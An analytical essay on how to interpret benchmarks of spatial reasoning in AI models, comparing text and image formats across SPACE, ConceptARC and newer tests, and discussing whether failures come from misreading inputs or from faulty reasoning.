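These assumptions are too harsh. The five-by-five view moves one cell at a time, so consecutive frames share 20 of their 25 cells, and a landmark that the model walks straight past stays in view for five frames. If the model read the landmark independently each time and went with the majority, it would place it correctly about 96% of the time. A direction question involves only two landmarks and the path between them, so misreading a frame elsewhere doesn't affect the answer. Real errors are probably not independent. If they cluster in a few crowded frames, more walkthroughs will be free of errors than the calculation suggests. But if the model misreads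 a landmark for the same reason every time, seeing it five times doesn't help.

The map images partially test whether misread landmarks are the main problem. GPT-4o located landmarks correctly in 93.6% of them, which raises the probability of reading 13 frames without an error from 9% to 42%. Yet it scored 29.5% on direction and 31.9% on distance, about the same as with text. If misreading were the main problem, scores on the shorter walkthroughs should have risen noticeably. The paper doesn't break the scores down by length, so the overall scores could hide such a gain.

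To join the frames into one map, a model has to work out which way the view moved between them, but the checks for the map formats don't test this, because none of their questions covers two frames at once. Only the first-person check tests it, and GPT-4o identified the movement 59.3% of the time. At that rate it would get five moves in a row right about 7% of the time. The first-person walkthroughs are far longer, and the models saw only every second frame, so each step could combine two movements. For the first-person format, trouble reading the movement is enough to explain the low scores.

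None of this can explain a failure on a perspective-taking image, because a single picture contains everything needed to answer the question. The model still has to get a few positions right together, and experiments on counting coloured blocks have measured how accuracy falls as the number of positions grows. But with only one image, errors can't build up across dozens of frames. Imprecise reading is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4o's 26.5%.

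### Easy questions and hard tasks

GPT-4o's results on the water level and selective attention images are exceptions to Ramakrishnan and colleagues' claim that models do much better on each check than on the matching task. The water level task has only 50 questions, so its sampling error is about 7 points, more than the 5-point gap between check and task. The check average also includes a question about whether the container holds any water, which both models always got right. On the other two questions, GPT-4o averaged 56.3%, slightly less than its 59.0% on the task.

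This may be because the task doesn't require knowing the container's angle. Still water is level however the container tilts, so a model can look for the option with a horizontal surface. The general claim is therefore wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The paper's own examples are the text maps and perspective taking, where the gaps are large.

A large gap between two tests is also hard to interpret if one is easier than the other. Psychologists ran into this problem when studying schizophrenia. Patients did worse than other people on almost every task, so researchers looked for specific deficits by finding tasks on which patients did especially badly. In *Problems in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficit* (1973), Chapman and Chapman argued that differences in difficulty between tasks distorted the findings of most of these studies.

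But a general weakness can produce that pattern without any specific deficit. Suppose a patient is worse at everything by the same amount. The patient might score 92% on an easy test where other people score 98%, and 38% on a harder test where others score 73%. (These figures assume a standard S-shaped curve relating ability to the chance of a right answer.) The gap is 6 points on the first test and 35 on the second, though the underlying weakness is the same. Chapman and Chapman explained in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984) that the gap tends to be largest on tests with high reliability and widely spread scores, which are usually tests with items of medium difficulty. They added that the problem affects research on children and people with brain damage, and many other comparisons of accuracy.

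SPACE compares easy reading questions with harder spatial ones, so it has the same problem. Kanade and Ganu show how much the difficulty of reading questions matters. People averaged 96.49% on their perception benchmark, while the best of eight models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about 50%. They chose the difficulty range by finding where GPT-4o began to fail often, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Even so, a model can pass SPACE's reading questions and fail others that people find easy, and the check doesn't establish which level of reading the spatial tasks require.

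The objection is less convincing when a model scores at chance on a task that people mostly get right, because a model with only a modest general weakness would normally score above chance. GPT-4o scored 28.7% on text-map direction questions, where people scored 66.7%. A general weakness would have to be large to explain that score, and it is not obvious why it would do so little damage to the reading answers. The objection is more convincing for middling scores, such as GPT-4o's 55.5% against people's 75% on perspective taking with text.

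Chapman and Chapman recommended matching the two tests in advance on reliability, difficulty and spread of scores, using only ordinary subjects. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* applies this approach to a verbal and a spatial memory task. The researchers multiplied each task's score variance by its reliability to estimate how sensitive the task was to a real difference. The result was 33.36 for the verbal task and 49.25 for the spatial one, and they treated the tasks as equivalent because the difference was not statistically significant. With only about two dozen participants, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence of a match. For SPACE, matching would mean writing reading questions that people get wrong about as often as the spatial ones. If models still passed the reading questions and failed the spatial ones, difficulty would no longer explain the gap.

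Another approach is to look for a double dissociation, in which one subject does well on task A and badly on task B while another does the reverse. Chater and Ganis (1991) give the example that some patients can walk but not run, but presumably none can run but not walk, because running demands more of the same legs. A gap in one direction may therefore mean only that one task is more demanding, which cannot by itself explain gaps in both directions.

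It is hard to solve a spatial problem about a grid without reading the grid, so a model that solved the problems but could not read the inputs would be very surprising. In two of SPACE's comparisons, however, the better reader is the worse solver. On perspective taking with text, GPT-4o reads better but GPT-4v solves more problems. On text maps, GPT-4v reads slightly better but GPT-4o averages higher on the five tasks (32.6% against 26.8%). Both models read well, though, and the differences in task scores are small for tests of this size. *Wanted*, a paper on studies of single patients, proposes that researchers establish a dissociation between abilities with formal statistical tests against a control group. SPACE has no such comparison for its reading questions.

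A fairer comparison for the spatial task would be a non-spatial task that requires as much reading and as many steps. For example, a model could add the numbers in three specified cells of the same array. If one model could do the addition but not the perspective taking, and another the reverse, poor reading could not explain both failures. Even then, the two skills might have a lot in common. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* considers two mechanisms that overlap almost completely. Damage to the small part that only one uses could still impair one task and spare the other.

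### Which SPACE findings hold up best

The results on direction and distance with maps are the strongest. The check asked for exact positions, while a rough idea of the layout would have been enough to beat chance comfortably, and people did much better from the same arrays. GPT-4o's 55.5% on perspective taking with text also shows that it could often work out an angle from a single grid. Its trouble with the maps therefore probably came earlier, when it had to combine many views into one layout, which is the skill these tasks are meant to test. The main remaining doubt is whether the models could read the movement from one frame to the next.

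The wording is also flawed. The printed direction prompts give angles from −180 to 180 degrees without stating whether clockwise is positive, although the perspective-taking prompts do state it. A model could work out the right angle but give it the wrong sign. However, people did well on the same questions, and the models did just as badly on distance, which has no sign.

Perspective taking with images provides the next strongest evidence of a missing skill, but it is considerably weaker. GPT-4o failed the task, but the check was too coarse to show that the model had located the objects correctly. It did much better with text, so it could evidently do some of the reasoning. Detail lost from the image explains the failure at least as well as a missing skill does.

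The first-person results are weaker still, because both models often misread the movement between frames. For the image versions of the water level and selective attention tasks, the check does not support the claim that the models lack spatial cognition. It has no bearing on the tasks it left out. The low mental rotation scores may well reflect poor spatial reasoning, but other experiments would have to show that.

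### A stronger check

A better check would cover the same items as the spatial task, at the same precision, and score each item separately. For a perspective-taking question, the researchers would ask the model in a separate conversation for the positions of the viewer, the object it faces and the target, and calculate the angle from its answers. If the option nearest that angle was correct, the model had read the item well enough to solve it. The accuracy required would then depend on the question instead of an arbitrary margin of error. For the map tasks, the researchers would also have to ask how the view moved between consecutive frames.

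Sometimes the averages from such a check would be enough to tell whether poor reading or poor reasoning is at fault. If a model reads a share *r* of the items well enough and solves a share *s* of all items, it can have solved at most *s*/*r* of the items it read well. GPT-4o solved 26.5% of the perspective-taking questions with images. If it had read 90% of them well, it would have solved at most 29% of those, and its reasoning would clearly be at fault. If it had read only 30% well, it could have solved up to 88% of those, and poor reading could explain nearly the whole failure. SPACE's check doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

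With middling scores, researchers need to compare the answers item by item. Imagine two models that each read 60 of 100 items well enough and solve 55:

| | Solved, of the 60 read well | Solved, of the 40 misread |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 10 |
| Model B | 33 | 22 |

Model A solves 75% of the items it read well and 25% of those it misread, which is chance level with four options. Better input would probably help it a lot. Model B solves 55% of both, so its mistakes have little to do with how well it read. SPACE reports only average scores, which look identical for the two models.

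Kanade and Ganu had already paired questions in this way in a preliminary study. They took 150 pictures from IQ-style tests, each with its original reasoning question, and added a perception question directly relevant to the reasoning, such as how many triangles the figure contained. They also marked the errors in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written reasoning by hand. The model got 41% of the reasoning questions right, but 29% of those correct answers contained a perception error, and only 54.8% had no errors. So neither a correct answer nor a wrong one proves whether the model read the picture correctly. Their perception questions could still be too coarse, since a model can count the triangles correctly without knowing which way they point.

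Even the stronger check would have a weakness, because a model may read the same picture differently in two conversations. The positions it reports need not be the ones it relied on when solving the problem. Asking for them in the same conversation would avoid this, but writing the positions down first might help the model find the answer. One compromise is to ask each question several times in separate conversations and count an item as well read only if the answers agree. People should also take both halves of the test. If they misplace objects in the arrays too, that would suggest the format is partly responsible for the model's reading errors.

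## Later models on text-only and image-based spatial tests

If models newer than those tested in SPACE can solve spatial problems in a format they read well, they have at least some spatial reasoning, and low scores in other formats need another explanation. Rerunning SPACE on them would be the most direct test, but nobody appears to have published SPACE results for models from 2025 or 2026. The evidence comes from other tests, so both the tasks and the models differ from those in SPACE.

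### Text tests that models have nearly solved

SnorkelSpatial, a test by the data company Snorkel AI, uses a square board described only in words. The model receives the coordinates and headings of a few particles, then a list of 10 to 200 actions. Particles and the board can each move one step or rotate in quarter turns. "Forward" depends on which way the particle or board is facing, and the particles move and turn with the board. At the end, the model must give a particle's position or heading, either on its own or relative to something else.

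In the published sample, a particle called P1 starts facing south. It moves one step backward, which doesn't change its heading, and later the board turns 180 degrees, which leaves P1 facing north. The other two actions concern a second particle and don't affect P1's heading.

GPT-5.4 scored 99% on the 330 problems, missing about three, while GPT-5 had scored 73.9%. Nineteen of the 33 models on the leaderboard scored between 11.8% and 15.5%, including GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4o. These nineteen range from small, cheap models to some of the strongest of early 2025, so scores this close together are probably about what guessing achieves.

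Misreading can hardly explain the low scores, because the problem states every position and action outright. This supports Ramakrishnan and colleagues' conclusion about models of that period. Lack of extended reasoning is another possible cause. The version of GPT-5 that answers without it scored about 15%, nearly 60 points below the version that reasons first. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which do reason at length, also scored about 15%.

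Snap, the company behind Snapchat, wrote its test with 3D software in mind. It has 80 questions in seven categories, and sixteen models completed it. GPT-5.5 came first with 75 correct answers (93.8%), followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 92.5%. Nine models made no mistakes on questions about relations between objects, and nine made none on arranging objects under constraints. Models did worst on vector methods, where the best score was 7 out of 12. GPT-5.5 made five mistakes in this category and answered the other 68 questions correctly, including those on changes of perspective.

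All sixteen models failed two of the vector questions. One asked for the direction to a character's left, and the other for the angle of a turn, with a plus or minus sign to show which way. The models often gave the direction to the right or the wrong sign. But the scores depend partly on programming style, because most of these questions require the answer as a short sequence of named operations, and the scorer rejects answers that leave out a required step, such as scaling a vector to length 1. A model that scores 7 out of 12 therefore didn't necessarily make spatial errors on the other five.

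### Text tests that still cause trouble

In *SpatialText*, Jiang, Qin and Li (2026) argue that language models rely on word associations instead of building an internal layout of the scene. For example, a model might put a bed next to a wall because the two words often occur together. They tested this with 485 questions about written descriptions of real rooms and 1,592 questions about scenes generated by a program.

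Jiang and colleagues' main example is a person lying on their back with their head to the north. The person's left is east, but the models tended to answer west. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how often "left" appears with "west" in text. But west is also correct for someone standing and facing north, so the models may have made a spatial mistake by treating the person as standing. Changing the head's direction to east would separate the two explanations. The correct answer would then be south, but a model that treated the person as standing and facing east would answer north, and one that relied on the association would still answer west.

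The paper has little evidence about frontier models, since all but a few of the models it tested have 7 to 14 billion parameters. The large model in its main results, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 80.6% on the questions about real rooms and 86.3% on those about changing perspective, which the paper calls a key bottleneck. Its score fell to 58.7% when the description was from an observer's or an object's own point of view, but there were only 46 such questions.

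Jiang and colleagues also say that models often do worse when a description is complete than when it leaves relations out, and they take this as a sign that the models never assemble a whole layout. But the models did better with the complete description in eight of the fourteen such comparisons that can be made from their table.

A larger text test gives a more mixed picture of a recent model. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SiT-Bench, a set of about 3,900 questions about scenes such as rooms, streets and robot workspaces, which are described in detailed text with distances and angles. Gemini 3 Flash had the best model score, 59.5%, compared with 74.4% for people and 27.3% for guessing. It did about as well as people on questions that required imagining another viewpoint (73% against 71%), but was well behind them on mental rotation of abstract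 coordinates (45% against 68%) and on mapping the scene (8% against 27%).

At least one recent model can therefore do perspective taking about as well as humans when the scene is given as text. Every model in SPACE had scored near chance on perspective taking with images.

Models can fail spatial tests even when the input is text. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models text puzzles from Spatial-Gym that require drawing a path through a grid while obeying several rules at once. For instance, the path may have to separate stones of different colours or enclose an area that a given set of shapes would fill. People solved 98.0% of the puzzles. The best of eight openly available models, GPT-OSS 120B, solved 16.0% when it moved one step at a time and 21.6% when it gave the whole path at once.

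The low scores mainly reflect trouble combining many constraints, only some of which are spatial, rather than trouble finding a way through the grid. GPT-OSS 120B reached the exit in 85% of the puzzles but usually broke a rule on the way. A standard shortest-path program that ignores the rules always reached the exit but solved only 6.4% of the puzzles.

Kaesberg and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a mid-sized vision-language model, with and without pictures of the puzzles. It solved 10.2% of the puzzles from text alone and 2.8% when it received a picture of each puzzle along with the text, about the same as a program that moved at random (2.4%). The text still contained everything the model needed, and people had solved the puzzles from the same pictures. So the model could do some of the reasoning, but the pictures interfered. The researchers suggest that it could not match the picture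 to the text and had particular trouble with grid positions.

### Image tests

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) present EASI, the broadest evaluation of 2025 models with images, in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*. They ran GPT-5 and other models on eight existing image and video benchmarks and adjusted the scores for guessing, so that 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect. With four options, the adjusted score is (accuracy − 25) / 75 × 100, so a model that gets 62.5% right scores 50.

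GPT-5 averaged 43.1 and people averaged 86.4. On CoreCognition, a benchmark of basic cognitive abilities, GPT-5 almost matched people (78.5 against 79.1). The gap was widest on MMSI, where each question involves several images (20.1 against 96.3). Cai and colleagues found that GPT-5 was about as good as people at estimating sizes and distances and at judging simple relations between objects, but far behind at working out an object's full shape, taking another perspective, and folding or assembling things.

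Results are similar on *SpatiaLab*, which uses realistic scenes. The best model scored 54.9% on its multiple-choice questions, compared with 87.6% for people. When models had to write their answers, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 54.3% to 40.9%. People's scores fell even further, to 64.9%, so low scores on written answers are partly due to the answer format.

*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating reading from reasoning. It tested 21 models on 3,862 questions about photographs of real rooms. Each question is about the room as it is, as it would be if one object moved, turned or disappeared, or as it would be if the whole layout rotated. The questions about the unchanged room serve as a rough check of whether a model can read the photographs, although many of them also require combining several views.

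Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best model, scoring 58.0% overall, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for guessing. It scored about 67% on the unchanged room, 45% when one object changed and 69% when the whole layout rotated. Because it got about a third of the questions wrong before it had to imagine any change, trouble taking in the room probably explains much of its low total. The drop to 45% suggests that it also had trouble predicting the effects of a change. Rotating the whole room apparently did not lower its score, but those questions ask only about directions, so the comparison is rough.

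Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on similar questions. Its score rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, higher than that of any of the models without this training. Such a large gain makes it less likely that the design of vision-language models imposes a fixed limit, but it doesn't show whether the training improved the model's reading of the inputs or its spatial reasoning.

Mental rotation remains difficult. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 40 problems that each ask which of three block figures can't be obtained by rotating a given figure. It scored 50%, compared with 79% for people in an earlier study and 33% for guessing. They then gave the model a tool that rotated the figures on command and returned new pictures. This helped little, with scores from 50% to 62.5% over ten runs. But when the tool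 could put the figures in a standard position, in which matching figures look identical, GPT-5.2 scored up to 97.5%.

So the model could see whether two figures were the same once they were lined up, but had difficulty lining them up. In a short follow-up, Hayashi and Hirata showed it pairs of pictures in which a figure had turned by 15 degrees. It named the direction correctly in one of six cases. Six is very few, but the result suggests that GPT-5.2 often couldn't see which way a figure had turned. If so, it couldn't have steered the tool properly however well it reasoned.

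Lin (2026), in *StateSight*, tested GPT-5.5 on three kinds of computer-drawn image. It scored 59.3% on identifying opposite faces of a folded cube, 33.3% on counting the blocks in a tower with some hidden, and 28.3% on counting the connected grey regions in a 10 by 10 grid. Thirty people averaged 80.8%, 68.8% and 64.3% on a smaller set. The model's scores are probably well below what it can do, because Lin switched off its extended reasoning and sent the images at low detail.

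In a smaller run, Lin asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to explain their answers, then sorted the 116 wrong answers by type of error. The model had misread the picture in 72 of them and used a faulty procedure in 41. This suggests that misreading was the main problem, although the sorting was automatic and relied on the models' explanations.

The newest models have not closed the gap. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026), which tests whether models can piece a scene together from several views, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 59.5, but succeeded in only 30.3% of navigation episodes. Every model recovered the relative layout of objects better than the actual distances in tabletop, indoor and outdoor scenes. Imprecise position estimates could therefore still be limiting models on harder tasks such as navigation.

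The contrast between formats is clearest for models that took both text-only and image-based tests. The next table also includes *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), an image-based test where the gap between people and the best model was largest in perspective taking. Scores are percentages, with people's scores in brackets where available.

| Model | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | SnorkelSpatial 99 | SpaceCast-Bench 37.7 (87.2); *Show, Don't Tell* 61.0 (87.8) |
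| GPT-5.5 | Snap's test 93.8 | StateSight 28.3 to 59.3 (64.3 to 80.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Snap's test 92.5; SiT-Bench 59.5 (74.4) | SpaceCast-Bench 56.7 (87.2) |

The pictures don't explain the whole difference. Gemini 3 Flash's two text scores are 33 points apart, while its scores on SiT-Bench and SpaceCast-Bench are 3 points apart. A test's difficulty can matter more than its format. To measure the effect of format alone, researchers need to give models the same puzzles in both text and image form, as they have done with ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles.

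### What a near-perfect text score shows

GPT-5.4's score of 99% shows that it can track positions and headings through long series of moves and turns. Guessing could not produce that score, and neither could word associations, since a program generates the moves and no familiar phrase indicates where a particle ends up. So the frontier models of 2026 have some spatial reasoning, whether or not those of 2024 did.

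But the text may have made the task easier. SnorkelSpatial gives the model every starting position and every move. In SPACE's text maps, the models had to work out direction and distance from a series of overlapping views, and they failed at both. GPT-5.4's score shows that it can handle long chains of moves when the moves are stated, but not whether it could infer them from such views.

Coordinates also allow a model to calculate an answer that a person might find by picturing the scene. In the perspective-taking grid where the viewer stands at the 7 and faces the 2, for example, the task is to find the angle to the 1. Counting columns to the right and rows upward from the viewer, the 2 is at (1, 0) and the 1 is at (−1, 1). For a viewer facing (*a*, *b*) and a target at (*c*, *d*), the anticlockwise angle has a sine proportional to *ad* − *bc* and a cosine proportional to *ac* + *bd*. Here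 these expressions equal 1 and −1, so the angle is 135 degrees.

Whether this counts as spatial reasoning depends partly on what the test is meant to measure. Hayashi and Hirata follow psychologists in distinguishing spatial imagery, holding a layout in mind and transforming it, from propositional reasoning, which works on symbols. The classic evidence that people use imagery comes from a 1971 experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, in which the time people took to compare two figures rose in proportion to the angle between them. A calculation takes the same number of steps at any angle. A model that calculates the answer can pass a test meant to measure imagery without using imagery.

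On the other hand, a ship's navigator who works out a position with tables and a pencil is surely reasoning about space. A list of coordinates that the model updates after every move also serves the purpose of a mental map, because the model can use it to work out spatial relations that nobody stated. Requiring imagery would define spatial reasoning by the method humans use, and some people report having no mental images at all.

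The spatial part of the problem is deciding that the viewer's heading runs from the 7 to the 2, and which sign means clockwise. The best objection is that a pocket calculator can evaluate *ad* − *bc* without any understanding of space, but it can't make those decisions. Models got such decisions wrong on Snap's vector questions, when they mistook the direction to a character's right for the direction to the left. A person who pictured the character would probably have noticed the mistake.

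Coordinate arithmetic should therefore count as spatial reasoning when the model sets up the calculation itself, though it isn't evidence of spatial imagery. With a photograph, the model first has to estimate the coordinates, and correct arithmetic on a wrong estimate usually gives a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made this kind of error when it misread points and then reflected them correctly.

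## The same puzzles given as numbers and as pictures

ConceptARC is a set of 480 small grid puzzles that researchers can write as numbers or draw as pictures without changing the solution. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, modelled it on ARC, a puzzle set François Chollet published in 2019 to measure abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The set covers 16 concepts, many of them spatial, such as inside and outside, above and below, and extending a line to a boundary. Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, which the researchers tried to keep easy for people.

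Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, used a simple puzzle of this kind as a worked example for OpenAI's models. Here is one of its pairs as numbers, without the spaces that separated the cells in the prompt:

```
Before     After
000000     000000
030000     003000
033300     003330
000300     000030
000000     000000
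000000     000000
```

And here is the same pair as a picture:

```
Before           After
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛🟩⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛🟩⬛⬛⬛
⬛🟩🟩🟩⬛⬛     ⬛⬛🟩🟩🟩⬛
⬛⬛⬛🟩⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛🟩⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛     ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
```

Each number stands for a colour, with 0 for the black background and 3 for green. The rule is to move the shape one cell to the right. The solver must move the pink shape (6) in the test grid the same way.

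### Accuracy in the two formats

SPACE's reading questions were easier than its spatial tasks, which made the gap between them hard to interpret. Giving a model the same puzzles as numbers and as pictures largely avoids this problem, because the intended rule and the right answer stay the same. If the model solves most of the puzzles as numbers and almost none as pictures, the puzzles can't be too hard for it, so something about the picture version must be causing the failures.

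Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with three 2025 reasoning models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The models had one attempt at each puzzle and needed to get every cell right, so guessing would score almost zero. In both formats, the models wrote their answers as grids of numbers. The human participants saw pictures and drew their answers with an editing tool. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with the models' reasoning effort set to medium.

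| Solver | Numbers | Pictures | Numbers, with Python | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| People | – | 73.0 | – | – |

Without Python, o3 did slightly better with numbers than people did with pictures, but each model solved only about one picture puzzle in twenty. The human score counts only first attempts, whereas Moskvichev and colleagues had reported about 91% because they allowed three.

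Claude's score with numbers is probably too low. It often wrote the right grid with the wrong brackets or separators, and accepting those answers raises its score from 60.2% to 72.5%. Its score with pictures stays at 5.2%, so the gap between the formats widens.

Comparing the two formats is less informative when a model does badly in both. GPT-4o, which also took the SPACE tests, solved 14.6% of the ConceptARC puzzles as numbers and none as pictures. Pictures lowered its score, but it would evidently have failed most of the puzzles anyway. An earlier comparison by Mitchell and colleagues used 48 especially simple puzzles. People solved 95% of them. GPT-4 solved 69% as text, while GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, solved at most 25% as pictures.

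### Grading the rules that models state

A wrong grid doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the puzzle or found the rule and then misapplied it. Beger and colleagues therefore had the model state the rule in words along with each grid, and they sorted these rules by hand into three classes. An "intended" rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An "unintended" rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and an "incorrect" rule doesn't fit the examples.

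In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. The three models, working from numbers, gave three different rules:

| Model | Rule, in short | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

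Grading the rules required judgement, so one researcher graded each rule, another reviewed the grade, and the team discussed doubtful cases. When four researchers independently graded the same 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70. That is good enough for comparing large groups of answers, but differences of a few points could come from the graders.

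A model's stated rule might not be the one it used, so the team also checked the rules against the grids the models produced. For every model and format, they judged that the two matched in more than 92% of the answers they could assess. But they must have been fairly lenient about mistakes on the picture puzzles. With Python, o3 gave an intended rule but a wrong grid for about a fifth of all picture puzzles, yet the graders counted only 2.6% of its assessable picture answers as mismatches. They seem to have accepted a grid if it looked like the stated rule applied to a misread picture. This is reasonable, but it means they partly assumed that the models misread the pictures, which is the explanation the check is used to support.

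The next table breaks down the rules as percentages of all 480 puzzles, in the setting with Python. The remaining rules were missing or too unclear to grade.

| Model and format | Right grid | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 75.6 | 57 | 29 | 14 |
| o3, pictures | 29.2 | 40 | 19 | 36 |
| Claude, numbers | 55.0 | 57 | 15 | 21 |
| Claude, pictures | 6.9 | 14 | 3 | 69 |
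| Gemini, numbers | 60.4 | 46 | 22 | 31 |
| Gemini, pictures | 5.8 | 24 | 6 | 68 |

When puzzles are given as numbers, accuracy can overstate a model's grasp of the concepts. For about 27% of the grids o3 got right, it gave an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the team could not classify 19% of people's rules for right answers. People also saw only pictures, and they might take similar shortcuts if they worked from numbers.

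When the puzzles are given as pictures, accuracy can understate how much a model understands. The clearest case is o3 without Python, which solved 5.6% of them but stated the intended rule for about 30%.

In the setting with Python, switching from numbers to pictures lowered accuracy by 46 points for o3 and by more than 40 for Claude. The share of rules that were the intended ones also fell by more than 40 points for Claude, but by only 17 for o3. So o3 could often get the idea of a puzzle from the pictures but not the details, whereas Claude usually didn't get the idea.

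A model can reason spatially and still produce an unintended rule. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a cell bordered an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues graded this rule as unintended because it works cell by cell rather than with whole objects. But tracing empty space to the edge is a valid way to find what lies outside a closed shape. The share of intended rules measures how often a model reasons with humanlike concepts, so it probably understates the model's ability to reason spatially in other ways.

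### Where the trouble with pictures lies

Beger and colleagues found that the models often got the size of the grid wrong when they worked from pictures. In the puzzle with the green shape, for example, a model that knew the rule would still give a wrong grid if it saw five columns instead of six. The team also looked for signs that a model had misread the picture, such as a wrong grid size, an object slightly out of place or a colour with the wrong number, and found them in 49% of o3's picture answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's, even with Python available.

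The effect of Python is further evidence that o3 had trouble reading the pictures. With Python, a model can run image-processing code that measures the grid and reads the colour of each cell. Access to Python raised o3's score on pictures from 5.6% to 29.2%. If Python had mainly helped o3 find or apply rules, it should have helped with numbers too, but o3's score on numbers went from 77.1% to 75.6%. Without Python, increasing o3's reasoning effort from low to medium didn't improve its score on pictures, which went from 6.7% to 5.6%.

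Python raised the other two models' picture scores by less than 2 points. They may have used the tool badly, or their errors may have had another cause. Even o3 with Python scored 46 points lower on pictures than on numbers, so either its code often failed to recover the whole grid or it had some other difficulty with pictures.

*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) varied the format separately for finding the rule and for applying it, to see which step suffers. It used puzzles from the original ARC set. In the first test, a model stated a rule from pictures or from numbers, then applied it using numbers. In the second, the model received the rule it had stated from pictures and applied it to grids shown as pictures or as numbers. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

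| Model | Rule found from numbers, applied with numbers | Rule found from pictures, applied with numbers | Rule found from pictures, applied with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Models did slightly better with pictures than with numbers at finding the rule, but much worse at applying it. Zhang and colleagues explain that a picture makes the overall pattern easy to see, but that models confuse neighbouring cells when they need the exact contents of one cell. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) used two-stage tests on similar puzzles and also attributed most failures to perception.

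Zhang and colleagues' finding that pictures help a model find the rule seems to conflict with Beger and colleagues' results, in which all three models stated the intended rule less often from pictures than from numbers. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues showed the model the example grids again when it applied the rule. If these grids were in numbers, the model could have corrected a rule it had misjudged from the pictures. Their experiment therefore shows that a rule found from pictures can be a useful start, but not that the model fully understood the puzzle from the pictures alone.

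### Reading the question or writing the answer

Beger and colleagues presented the puzzles as numbers or as pictures but always asked for the answer in numbers. When the puzzle was in numbers, a model could copy unchanged cells straight into its answer. When it was a picture, the model had to convert every colour to the right number and write out the whole grid, so some of the lost accuracy may come from writing the answer rather than reading the picture. A full comparison would also test picture answers to both kinds of question.

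The size of the answer seems to matter. In the counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row or column, o3 with Python solved 53% as pictures, compared with 61% for people. In the "clean up" puzzles, where the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce everything else, o3 solved 23% as pictures, compared with 89% for people. But o3 solved only 47% of the clean-up puzzles as numbers, so large answers are a problem in both formats.

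The wording of the picture prompt may also have lowered the models' scores by a few points. It allowed them to describe the final grid in natural language using the colour numbers, and gave a grid of numbers as an example. Some models described the grid in words, and the researchers marked those answers wrong. This happened only with pictures, and not often.

Picture puzzles remain hard for models even when they don't have to answer with a grid of numbers. Mitchell and colleagues asked GPT-4V only to describe the output grid and give its dimensions, because it could not reliably turn pictures into numbers. It still solved no more than a quarter of the simplest puzzles. In *MMGR* (2025), an image-generating model called Nano-banana Pro answered ARC puzzles by drawing the output grid, and got about 30% right. These results suggest that having to answer in numbers isn't the main obstacle, but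 they don't show how much o3 would gain from answering another way, because the models and puzzles were different.

### How far the scores with numbers can be trusted

The score with numbers is used to measure what a model can do once it has read the puzzle, but numbers also carry information that pictures lack. The colours have no natural order, but the numbers that stand for them do, so a model can mistake the fact that 7 is larger than 4 for part of the rule.

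Claude did this in a puzzle where the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Its rule was to return the second smallest of the values that occur least often, or the only one if there was just one. If the examples turned the row 1 4 7 into 4 and the row 3 5 8 into 5, Claude's rule would fit both. But for the row 6 2 9, it would give 6, while the middle colour is 2. In the actual puzzle, the rule happened to produce the right answer.

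The grades for o3 suggest that working from numbers makes such shortcuts more likely. Of its rules that fitted the examples, 16% were unintended when it worked from pictures alone, and 34% when it worked from numbers. With pictures and Python, the share was 32%, probably because the code turned the pictures into numbers, which gave o3 the exact contents of the cells but also made the shortcuts available again.

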